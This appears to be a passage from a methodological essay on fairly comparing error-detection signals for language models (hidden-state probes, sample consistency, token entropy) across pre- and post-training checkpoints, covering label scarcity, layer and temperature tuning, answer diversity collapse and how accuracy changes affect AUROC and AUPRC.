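The largest model's advantage appears more than twice as large with 1,000 labels as with a million. Most of the extra gap arises because the small model's probe is still far from its floor. The formula's predictions differ from the measured values by 0.03 on average and 0.115 at most, and it probably understates the problem at these two sizes. Fitting a separate constant for each model, instead of the shared B, gives predictions of 0.54 and 0.86 at 1,000 labels, a gap of 0.32.

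The constants apply to a probe that reads every layer at every token. A linear probe on the last token follows a more gradual curve and gets near its floor with fewer labels. It beat the larger probe by up to 0.28 on Qwen2.5 72B with 32 labels, but did worse by 0.08 on the 0.5B model with a million labels. So the type of probe also has to stay the same across checkpoints.

The figures come from a different task. Wu and Wei's probes judged supplied statements, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" against a version with "United States Marine Corps", and did not predict whether the model's own answer would be wrong. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) shows how much the task can matter. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a probe trained on supplied true and false answers had an AUROC of 0.943 on answers of the same kind. Scoring the model's own answers by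 the difference between the two groups' average states gave an AUROC of 0.477. The laws are a good reason to expect that small label budgets exaggerate differences between checkpoints, but their constants can't predict an AUROC for a model's own errors.

### Probe results on OLMo checkpoints

Wu and Wei also tested last-token probes at several points in OLMo 3's training, again on true and false statements. With a million labels, the AUROC for the 7B model rose from 0.714 after 10,000 steps to 0.849 at the end of the first pre-training stage and 0.889 in the released base model. For the 32B model, it rose from 0.823 after 15,000 steps to 0.897 and then 0.928.

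Post-training raised it further, but by how much depended on the label budget:

| Model | Labels | Base | Post-trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.05–0.07 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.889 | 0.904 | 0.015 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.04–0.05 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.928 | 0.938 | 0.010 |

Post-training seems to help probes three to five times as much with 1,000 labels as with a million. It adds some readable information, but it mainly makes the information easier to find from few examples. With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints were within 0.002 of each other, so SFT accounts for nearly all the gain. With 1,000 labels, DPO appeared to add another 0.02 at 7B and nothing at 32B.

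Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern at all seven sizes. In Wu and Wei's fits, the last-token probe's error on a 7B base model falls halfway to its floor with about 106 labels. On the Instruct version, it is already past halfway with 32 labels, the smallest budget they tried. The pattern may not hold for every family. A post-trained 27B Qwen3.5 model had an error 0.005 higher than the law predicts for a base model of that size.

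In the OLMo 2 7B study, the main change also came at SFT, where probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. It then levelled off through DPO and the final version. But that probe recovered information given in the prompt, so the two studies don't show whether SFT makes a model's own factual errors easier to detect.

### Errors become scarce as accuracy rises

Wu and Wei could give every model the same labels because the statements were fixed in advance. When the labels mark a model's own errors, the number of errors available depends on its accuracy. A model that answers 1,000 questions makes 400 errors at 60% accuracy but only 50 at 95%. Setting aside a fifth of the questions for testing leaves 320 and 40 errors for training.

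Suppose researchers train each probe on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which gives 640 examples at the weaker checkpoint and 80 at the stronger one. For a 7B model, the Qwen2.5 law predicts AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.52. This is only an illustration, because the law was fitted to another task. Both predictions are for the same model, so the drop of 0.11 comes entirely from having fewer labels. If verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.58 at both checkpoints, the probe would score higher than verbal confidence at the weaker checkpoint and lower at the stronger one.

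The simplest way to collect more errors is to grade more questions of the same kind. A checkpoint with 95% accuracy makes about 400 errors on 8,000 questions. Choosing harder questions only for the stronger checkpoint would require fewer questions but would change the test. Sampling ten answers to each question also produces more wrong answers, but many repeat the same mistake and add little to the probe's training.

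Artificial errors are plentiful but change what the probe learns. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) trains probes at RL checkpoints on arithmetic errors planted in correctly solved problems. Goel and colleagues found that a probe for planted errors may be no use for predicting wrong final answers. In *LUMOS* (2026), each question contributes one correct answer and one wrong answer that the model generated. If the model never gave a wrong answer, one is taken from the other answer choices. Probes for more accurate checkpoints are therefore trained on more wrong answers that the checkpoint never gave.

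Sometimes a checkpoint makes too few errors to support a conclusion. In one test of predicting a program's output, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model, fewer than the minimum of 40 set beforehand, so it treated the negative result as inconclusive. A minimum like this should apply to every checkpoint, and it's easier to set before anyone has seen the AUROCs.

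### Choose the layer and the tuning without the test answers

The best layer for a probe differs between models. On the seven Qwen2.5 sizes, Wu and Wei found the best layer between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. Probing the last layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.084 at 0.5B but only 0.018 at 72B. Comparing these two models at their last layers would therefore add about 0.07 to the 72B model's AUROC advantage.

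Trying every layer and keeping the best is fair only if the test answers aren't used to choose it. Suppose the probes are no better than chance at all 32 layers of a model, and the test set has 200 questions. A checkpoint with 60% accuracy makes 80 errors, and the standard deviation of AUROC from chance alone is about 0.04. A checkpoint with 95% accuracy makes 10 errors, and the standard deviation is about 0.09. The best of 32 independent tries is typically two standard deviations above the average, so the "best layer" would score about 0.59 at the first checkpoint and 0.69 at the second. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favours the checkpoint with fewer errors. For this reason, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* excludes an older set of its own results, in which the layer was chosen by test accuracy.

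Cross-validation within the training questions avoids the problem. Researchers divide those questions into five parts, train a probe for each layer on four parts and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has been held out once. They pick the layer with the highest average score, retrain its probe on all the training questions and evaluate it once on the test questions.

Across three base models and three datasets of supplied answers, Lee and colleagues found that probes had an average AUROC of 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best single layer. Averaging the probes from five layers chosen by cross-validation gave 0.954. A fixed depth is therefore a reasonable choice when errors are too scarce to search for the best layer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) read all twelve of their models at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of depth, fractions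 they chose before seeing any results.

Regularization, the penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training set, needs the same care. In Lee and colleagues' tests on assistants, strengthening it raised the average AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. Instruction tuning raised the figure for Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.008. Tuning the penalty at one checkpoint and using the default at the other could easily produce a larger difference than the one under study.

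The type of probe can even reverse a trend. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, predicted the errors of three Qwen3 models with a linear probe and with a richer one that adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input. These are the AUROCs on trivia questions:

| Probe | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| With trainable input vectors | 0.793 | 0.856 | 0.868 |

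As the model grows, the linear probe gets slightly worse at detecting errors, while the richer probe gets better. The two don't always disagree, since both did worse on larger models for school mathematics and both did better for medical questions. The researchers tuned the probes unequally. They chose the linear probe's layer on validation data but kept its penalty fixed, while the richer probe had more settings to search. That search may explain part of the richer probe's advantage on large models.

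### Class balance, splits by question and shuffled labels

When 95% of the training answers are correct, a probe can get a low average loss by giving nearly every answer a high score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) corrects a similar imbalance by discarding examples from the larger class until the training set is evenly split, and leaves the test set at its natural mix. Giving the rare errors more weight in training has much the same effect and keeps all the correct answers. Either method works as long as the same one is used for every checkpoint.

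All answers to a question must be on the same side of the split. If seven of the ten answers to the Hungerford question are in the training set and three are in the test set, a probe can identify the question and output the label it was trained on. Post-training makes this worse because it makes the ten answers more alike, so the label of one better predicts the labels of the others. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) groups its cross-validation folds by question, which also prevents this problem when choosing settings. Rephrasings of a question belong in the same group as the original, and every checkpoint should use the same split.

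Shuffling the labels checks the whole procedure for leaks. Researchers reassign the labels at random, repeat every step including the choice of layer, and compute the AUROC against the shuffled labels. It should average 0.5 over many repeats. Lee and colleagues got 0.500, with a spread of 0.003. If the data has several answers per question, each question's labels should move together to another question. Shuffling them answer by answer breaks up the repeated labels that make question leaks possible, so the test would pass even if answers to the same question were in both the training and test data.

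A shuffled result near 0.5 rules out these leaks, but it doesn't show that the probe uses anything beyond the wording of the question, because shuffling the labels also breaks their connection to the wording.

### What the text alone can predict

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same questions and labels as the probe but without access to the hidden states. It may use the words of the question and answer, their lengths, or both. If it does as well as the probe, there is no evidence that the hidden states add anything.

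In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder. To remove this shortcut, the researchers also estimated how each coordinate of the hidden state varies with prompt length, subtracted that variation, and trained a probe on the rest.

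Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text baseline to check six popular benchmarks for detecting false answers. In four of them, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. Their baseline measured how similar the words of an answer were to those of the reference. On HaluEval, one of the four, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but its AUROC fell to 0.62 when they let the model write its answers freely.

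On HaluBench, where the prompt contains no answer, two kinds of supervised probe still reached 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give two values for the baseline, about 0.50 and 0.77, so it is less clear how much of this score goes beyond the text. The 0.144 margin they report for their probe fits the higher value. On RAGTruth, another benchmark of freely written answers, both probes scored slightly below 0.5, so a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

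A baseline that measures similarity to the reference answer tests the design of a benchmark. Applied to a checkpoint's own answers, it would nearly amount to grading them, so a text classifier trained on the question and answer is more suitable. The classifier has to be retrained at each checkpoint because post-training changes the text. For example, an assistant might write longer or more hedged answers when it is wrong, which would help both the classifier and the probe. If both scores rise by 0.08 between the base model and the assistant, the probe's gain is not evidence that the hidden states became more informative.

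A probe on finished answers may also detect errors in text that its model didn't write. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on three Qwen3 models, each with its own model's answers, then used every detector to score the answers of all three. The largest model's detector was typically the best, including on answers the smaller models had written. A later checkpoint's probe might therefore improve because the checkpoint has learned more facts and its states better distinguish wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. To check this, researchers can run every checkpoint's answers through one fixed model and train a probe on that model's states. A probe that uses only the question avoids the problem.

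### Learning curves at equal numbers of errors

A single AUROC per checkpoint hides the label budget, so it's better to train each probe several times on growing numbers of errors. A fair procedure looks like this:

1. Choose one set of questions, divide it by question into training and test parts, and use the same division at every checkpoint.
2. Grade each checkpoint's answers and count the training errors. The checkpoint with the fewest sets the upper limit for the main comparison.
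3. Train probes on 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 errors, as far as the supply allows, with an equal number of correct answers each time. Repeat each size with several random draws.
4. Search the same relative depths and the same penalties at every checkpoint, by cross-validation within the drawn examples. Try the same types of probe everywhere.
5. Train the text-only baseline on the same draws, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels.
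6. Test each probe once, on the same questions as verbal confidence and consistency.

If the accurate checkpoint has only 40 training errors, the main comparison has to be at 25 errors. Longer curves for the other checkpoints are worth plotting because they show whether 25 was nearly enough or far too few.

Suppose a base model's probe has an AUROC of 0.70 with 40 errors and 0.82 with 320, while the assistant's has 0.74 with 40 and no more errors are available. The base model seems to be ahead by 0.08 when all the data is used, but the assistant is ahead by 0.04 when both probes get 40 errors. We can't tell from either comparison which would be ahead with 320 errors each, because the base model's AUROC was still rising as errors were added and the assistant's may have been too. The difference is much better evidence about what the hidden states contain once AUROC has levelled off at both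 checkpoints. Until then, it measures how well a probe works with that many labels, which can still be what a developer needs to know if no more errors will ever be available.

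## Sample answers when post-training has made them more alike

Consistency needs no training, so it avoids the shortage of errors that affects probes. But it can only flag a wrong answer if the sampled answers disagree, and post-training tends to make them agree. Agreement also depends on the sampling settings, and the same settings can affect a base model and its assistant very differently.

### From one question to an agreement score

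Computing consistency takes four steps, each with its own settings:

1. Draw k answers to the question. With ten samples, the share of the largest group moves in steps of 0.1 and entropy can't exceed ln 10 = 2.30. With 50 samples, the steps are 0.02 and the maximum is 3.91, so k should be the same at every checkpoint.
2. Choose how random the draws are. The main setting is the temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next token.
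3. Group the answers by meaning, for instance with the two-way entailment rule of Farquhar and colleagues.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, or the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer. The correctness label belongs to the greedy answer, so changing the temperature changes the scores but not the labels.

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers at this temperature, reduced each to a short standard form, and used the share of the largest group of matching answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated: when the largest group held 70% of the samples, it was correct about 70% of the time. The researchers reason that if such a group were correct only 60% of the time, moving some probability away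 from it would lower the pre-training loss, so pre-training should already have closed the gap. SFT uses the same kind of loss, but DPO and RL don't. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the DPO checkpoint was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT checkpoints were better calibrated.

### Why one temperature gives unequal randomness

At temperature T, the model picks token i with probability

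pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where pᵢ is its probability at a temperature of 1. Suppose the answer to the Hungerford question is a single token. The base model gives "England" 70% and "Hungary" 30%, while the assistant gives them 97% and 3%.

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "England", T = 1 | 70% | 97% |
| Chance that ten samples agree, T = 1 | 3% | 74% |
| Probability of "England", T = 0.5 | 84% | 99.9% |
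| Chance that ten samples agree, T = 0.5 | 19% | 99% |

You would have to sample the assistant at a temperature of about 4.1 for it to give "England" a 70% probability, as the base model does. In a longer answer, that temperature would apply to every token and probably produce nonsense.

Many researchers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of p. With p = 0.95 and a temperature of 1, it keeps both answers for the base model in this example but only "England" for the assistant, so the assistant's samples always agree. When measuring consistency, it's safer to turn top-p off by setting p to 1.

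*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the difference in real models with a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. At the same settings (T = 1, p = 0.9), it was two to five times higher in base models than in the assistants trained from them, and at the start of an answer the gap could be as large as 12 against 1.2. Sampling settings have less effect on an assistant because it has so few plausible tokens to choose from. A base model's branching factor also dropped when its reply began with words typical of an assistant, so any prefill should be the same at both checkpoints.

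More training doesn't by itself make a model's sample answers more alike. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' draws were from a distribution they were asked to sample from, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.203 for a Qwen2.5 base model and 0.168 after trillions more tokens of ordinary pre-training, but 0.540 after instruction tuning.

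### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

The Olmo 3 checkpoints make it possible to locate the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt at T = 0.6 and p = 0.95, turned each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and averaged the distances between the embeddings. These are the changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

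| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

Both full lines keep about a third of the original diversity, but they lose the rest at different stages. Think's SFT data came from only two teacher models, and that stage removed most of the diversity, leaving little for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT data had more varied sources, but its SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the −38 combines a large loss with a partial recovery. The design can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of retraining a model that had already lost diversity.

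The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, SFT cost the Instruct line only 8% and DPO cost it 48%. Most of the other tasks involve writing, code or mathematics. (Some overlap with Olmo's post-training data, but the pattern was the same on those that don't.)

The developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, so sampling it at 0.6 like the other models might have understated its diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that the lower temperature, together with a different top-p, reduced the base model's diversity by 11% on average, far less than the 62% lost at SFT. They also switched off the written reasoning in the Think models, which roughly doubled diversity on summaries but restored none on mathematics.

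### Fewer wrong answers or narrower correct ones

Sampled answers can become more alike because fewer of them are wrong. If the base model gives the correct answer, "England", seven times out of ten and the assistant gives it ten times out of ten, the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0. This part of the lost diversity comes from the assistant being more reliable on the question, and the signal correctly reflects that.

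To separate real narrowing from the effect of having fewer wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues also computed diversity using only the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average distance between all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, so about 70% of the loss remains when wrong answers are excluded. The researchers report shares of 57 to 64% for mathematics, 83% for following formatting instructions and under 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

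For error detection on factual questions, narrowing among correct answers is mostly harmless. All correct answers to the Hungerford question mean the same thing, so they belong in one group, and variation in their wording raises the entropy only if the grouping method wrongly puts paraphrases in different groups. Narrowing among wrong answers does harm the signal, as when "Hungary" goes from seven answers out of ten to all ten. The split doesn't measure that narrowing separately.

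After post-training, repeated samples can carry little extra information. Majority voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy at every checkpoint, including the base model, because the most common answer was often a misconception.

### Questions with only one group of answers

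Consistency can't distinguish between questions whose samples all fall into a single group. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted how often this happens on the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, with ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. For Qwen3-14B, it happened on 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% after post-training.

The second figure depends heavily on the grouping method. Liu's main method compares pairs of neighbouring letters and joins two answers if enough of the pairs match. The study also tried embeddings and two-way entailment on the post-trained model:

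| Grouping method | Questions | Share with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (three model sizes) | 200 | 6–9% |
| Letter pairs | 200 | 28.5% |
| Letter pairs | 790 | 40% |
| Embeddings | 790 | 79% |

Semantic entropy normally groups answers by entailment, which gives the lowest figures. Liu argues that entailment splits answers that differ only in detail, as it did in the work of Farquhar and colleagues. But comparing letters has the opposite weakness at the base checkpoint, where ten samples formed 9.26 groups on average, many of which may differ only in wording. If nearly every question has close to ten groups, entropy stays near its maximum and is almost as uninformative as when it stays at zero. A grouping method is useful for the comparison only if it lets entropy vary across questions at both checkpoints.

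The effect was much weaker in other model families. The share was 5.5% for post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for post-trained Mistral 7B. In the Zephyr family, it rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. In the Tulu 3 family, it was 0% after SFT and 0.5% after DPO and RL.

This single-author study uses models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and its main tests stop answers after 40 tokens. In a test on 50 questions, raising that limit to 200 tokens cut the share of single-group questions from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts match less closely. The reported thresholds are also inconsistent. A stricter matching rule can only split groups, so it shouldn't raise the share, yet the paper reports a rise from 28% to 55% as the required match goes from 0.3 to 0.5. Post-training does seem to make answers more alike, as it did for Olmo 3, but 28.5% is not a reliable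 estimate for other models. Counting the single-group questions at one's own checkpoints takes little work and needs no correctness labels.

### How ties limit AUROC

Call an answer unanimous if all the samples for its question agree with it. Let u be the share of correct answers that are unanimous and w the share of wrong ones. Now draw one correct and one wrong answer at random:

- Both are unanimous, with probability uw. They tie, which counts as half.
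- Only the wrong one is unanimous, with probability (1 − u)w. It gets the higher score, which counts as nothing.
- The wrong one is not unanimous, with probability 1 − w. At best, the correct answer always has the higher score, which counts as one.

Adding these up gives

AUROC ≤ uw/2 + (1 − w) = 1 − w(1 − u/2).

Suppose the samples are unanimous for 60% of a base model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The AUROC of consistency can't exceed 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. If post-training raises the shares to 95% and 70%, the limit falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.525 = 0.63. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would then beat consistency, however well consistency ranked the remaining answers. The same limit applies to any score with many ties at the top, including verbal confidence when a model keeps giving the same round number.

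The two shares have opposite effects on the limit. If only u rose to 95%, the limit would rise slightly, from 0.86 to 0.895. If only w rose to 70%, it would fall to 0.51, so the whole decline comes from unanimous wrong answers.

But w can rise even if no wrong answer becomes more consistent. Suppose a base model makes 400 errors on 1,000 questions and 80 of them are unanimous, so w is 20%. Post-training then corrects 300 of the other 320 and leaves the 80 unchanged. Now 80 of the remaining 100 errors are unanimous, so w is 80%. The AUROC of consistency will probably fall, although the number of unanimous errors is the same. It therefore helps to report the number of unanimous errors per 1,000 questions alongside w.

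Something similar happens as models get larger. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as unanimous if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama assistants with 1 to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer with size, while unanimous ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. The researchers then tested detectors on each type of error separately. These are averages over four models on TriviaQA:

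| Signal | AUROC, unanimous errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Probe | 0.83 | 0.93 |

When every wrong answer is unanimous, w is 1 and the limit is u/2, which is never more than 0.5. The 0.46 for semantic entropy is close to that. The probe also does worse on unanimous errors but loses far less. If 20% of the errors are unanimous, these figures combine to 0.82 for semantic entropy and 0.91 for the probe. At 70%, they combine to 0.60 and 0.86. The probe's lead would grow from 0.09 to 0.26 with no change in how well either signal handles each type. (This again combines results from separately trained probes.)

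RL can make a model's answers more unanimous, whether they are right or wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) drew 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems before and after training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Of the problems the model had answered correctly 65 to 128 times before training, 83% rose above 128 afterwards. Of those it had answered correctly one to four times, 61% stayed in that range and 17% fell to zero. The entropy of the responses fell at all levels of difficulty. The hard problems probably gained less because the training method compares several answers to the same problem. If all of them are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to training, and updates from easier problems can make its rare correct answers even rarer.

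Post-training can also be designed to make sampled answers agree when they are correct but not when they are wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* adds a reward for this purpose, based on how much the sampled answers agree.

### Tune the temperature for each checkpoint

Some ties are avoidable. Suppose an assistant gives its wrong answer to one question a probability of 97% and its correct answer to another 99.9%, with the rest on a single alternative in each case. Consistency should rank the second answer higher, but ten samples will often be unanimous for both:

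| Setting | Wrong answer unanimous | Correct answer unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, T = 1 | 74% | 99% |
| Ten samples, T = 2 | 20% | 73% |
| 50 samples, T = 1 | 22% | 95% |

Raising the temperature or drawing more samples makes the difference visible. Some evidence suggests that a higher temperature can partly undo the effect of post-training. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an RLHF-trained model looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. The researchers warned that more intensive RL might cause distortions that temperature can't repair. In Liu's test on 50 questions, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 62% to 38%, so many ties remained.

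The best temperature can also differ between checkpoints. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) found different optimal temperatures for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Its method needs no labels and raises the temperature until token entropy starts to climb steeply, a sign that the text is about to deteriorate. Using a different temperature for each question is probably unnecessary. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), the ideal mix of temperatures was usually only modestly better than a single temperature tuned to the number of samples. Both studies optimized for correct answers, though, and the temperature that gives the most accurate votes may not give the best AUROC.

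For error detection, researchers can try the same list of temperatures at every checkpoint, say 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.3 and 1.6, and keep the one with the highest AUROC for each checkpoint. As when choosing a probe's layer, they should use only training questions, with the same number of errors at each checkpoint. They should report results at a temperature of 1 alongside the tuned ones because, as with prompt formats, comparing checkpoints at a shared setting is different from comparing each at its best setting.

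An assistant that can answer more questions correctly should also give more consistent answers across samples. Choosing temperatures that give both checkpoints the same average entropy would remove that gain in consistency.

### More samples and token-level scores

Drawing more samples doesn't change the quality of each answer, but 50 samples take five times as much compute as ten. More samples also help only if the model gives its wrong answers a little less probability than its correct ones. If it gives a wrong answer 99.9% probability, 50 samples will still be unanimous 95% of the time. In Liu's data, going from three samples to ten lowered the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group only from 46% to 40%. This may be partly due to the grouping method, which joins two answers whenever a chain of similar answers connects them, because extra samples can complete such a chain.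 Before drawing more samples for every question, a researcher can draw 50 for a few hundred questions, compute u, w and AUROC from the first 10, 20 and 50, and see whether they are still changing.

Token-level scores can differ between two questions even when all the samples for each question agree. The simplest is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the greedy answer, which needs only one answer. On questions with a single group, where consistency has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, Liu measured 0.603 for token entropy. The improvement is small, and the labels came from a language model that agreed only moderately with the reference answers. Token probability was similarly weak on Tan and colleagues' unanimous errors, averaging 0.57 on TriviaQA.

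Token probabilities are mainly useful here as a comparison with sample consistency. In the Zephyr family, average token entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, which is still two-thirds of the base value. If the AUROC of consistency drops between two checkpoints while that of token entropy holds steady, the next-token probabilities still carry information about errors that is missing from the samples, and a higher temperature or more samples may recover some of it. If both drop, the model's confidence may no longer differ between right and wrong answers, or the remaining errors may be harder to detect.

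## Measure how well a signal ranks answers when accuracy has changed

A later checkpoint usually gets more questions right, even when graders, prompts, probes and sampling settings are comparable. This leaves fewer errors to detect, and often different ones. Depending on the metric, this change can make a signal look better, worse or the same.

### When accuracy leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, so it depends on how the scores are spread within each group, not on how many answers are in each. In the running example of 1,000 answers, 68% of the correct answers have a high score, 26% a middle one and 6% a low one. Among the wrong answers, the shares are 8%, 39% and 52%. If these shares stay fixed, AUROC is 0.857 at any accuracy, whether 305 answers are wrong or 50.

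Training rarely keeps them fixed. For that, errors would have to disappear evenly from all score levels, and the corrected answers would have to take on scores typical of correct answers. Suppose a new checkpoint corrects 60% of the errors at every level, but every answer keeps its old score. The 183 newly correct answers still have the scores of wrong ones. They make up 183/878 = 21% of all correct answers, and the signal can do no better than chance at telling them from the remaining errors. So

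AUROC = 0.79 × 0.857 + 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Real corrections are usually uneven too. Tan and colleagues found that larger models mostly stop making the errors on which their repeated answers disagree, but still make those on which the answers all agree.

### Two corrections with opposite effects on AUROC

Now suppose two different later checkpoints, each of which gives every question the same score as before. One corrects 120 of the low-score errors, and the other corrects all 25 high-score errors. The cells show correct and wrong answers:

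| Score | Original | 120 low-score errors corrected | 25 high-score errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 475 / 25 | 475 / 25 | 500 / 0 |
| Middle | 180 / 120 | 180 / 120 | 180 / 120 |
| Low | 40 / 160 | 160 / 40 | 40 / 160 |
| Accuracy | 69.5% | 81.5% | 72.0% |
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.684 | 0.907 |

After the low-score corrections, counting pairs as before gives an AUROC of (83,200 + ½ × 39,875) / (815 × 185) = 0.684.

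The drop matters to someone who sends low-score answers to a human checker. The share of all errors that the checker sees falls from 52% to 22%, and the share of checked answers that are wrong falls from 80% to 20%. But the drop isn't evidence that the signal deteriorated, since no score changed. It also doesn't hurt anyone who accepts answers above a threshold. The high-score answers still include 25 errors, and the high- and middle-score answers together still include 145. Someone who accepts every answer gets 185 errors instead of 305.

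If a probe gave low scores to the 120 corrected errors and verbal confidence didn't, the probe could drop below verbal confidence in the ranking. The new ranking would be valid for the new checkpoint, because both signals are evaluated on the same answers, but it wouldn't show that post-training had damaged the probe.

One check is to compute AUROC only on questions whose label is the same at both checkpoints. Here, 695 answers are correct both times and 185 are wrong both times. AUROC on these is 0.78 at both checkpoints, so the signal ranks them as well as it did before. The check leaves out the corrected questions, and errors that survive training may be unusually hard to detect, so it's best reported alongside the ordinary AUROC.

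### Does AUROC reward less accurate models?

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that AUROC can make a worse model look better. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 of them. They then replaced its least confident correct predictions with wrong ones, without changing any confidence scores. With 300 predictions replaced, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3% but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. This is the low-score correction in reverse. The altered model was not more accurate than the original at any threshold. The researchers conclude that AUROCs can be compared fairly only between signals for the same predictions.

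Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) object in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* that a model that changes its prediction is unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence. This is a fair point about the size of the effect in practice, but it applies less to a probe that reads the question before the model answers.

Ding and colleagues also take the example to its limit, replacing predictions until AUROC reaches 1. Some threshold then separates all correct predictions from all wrong ones, so users can avoid every error. But the same threshold on the original model accepts exactly the same predictions, all of them correct. The user has gained nothing, and some rejected predictions that used to be right are now wrong. AUROC correctly measures the separation, but they are right that the system is no better.

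In the reply's test of 484 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. An updated study of 523 classifiers, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), again found a correlation of 0.03.

So AUROC doesn't favour inaccurate models in general. But the overall correlation of 0.03 hides strong correlations in opposite directions within model families. Galil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 among 20 vision transformers (ViT), −0.68 among 28 models of a related design (XCiT) and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNetV2 models. Two checkpoints of a language model also belong to one family, so the overall correlation is weak evidence that a change in accuracy won't affect their AUROC.

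Results for language models also differ on whether AUROC rises or falls with accuracy. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and task performance over nine combinations of model and task. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy is −0.8 for four smaller models on TriviaQA. Four models are too few for a general conclusion, but no single correction for accuracy would fit every comparison.

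### AUPRC depends on the error rate

Some researchers replace AUROC with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. If we flag low-score answers as probably wrong, precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that we flag. Lowering the bar for a flag step by step gives

AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ,

where Pₖ and Rₖ are precision and recall after step k, and R₀ is 0.

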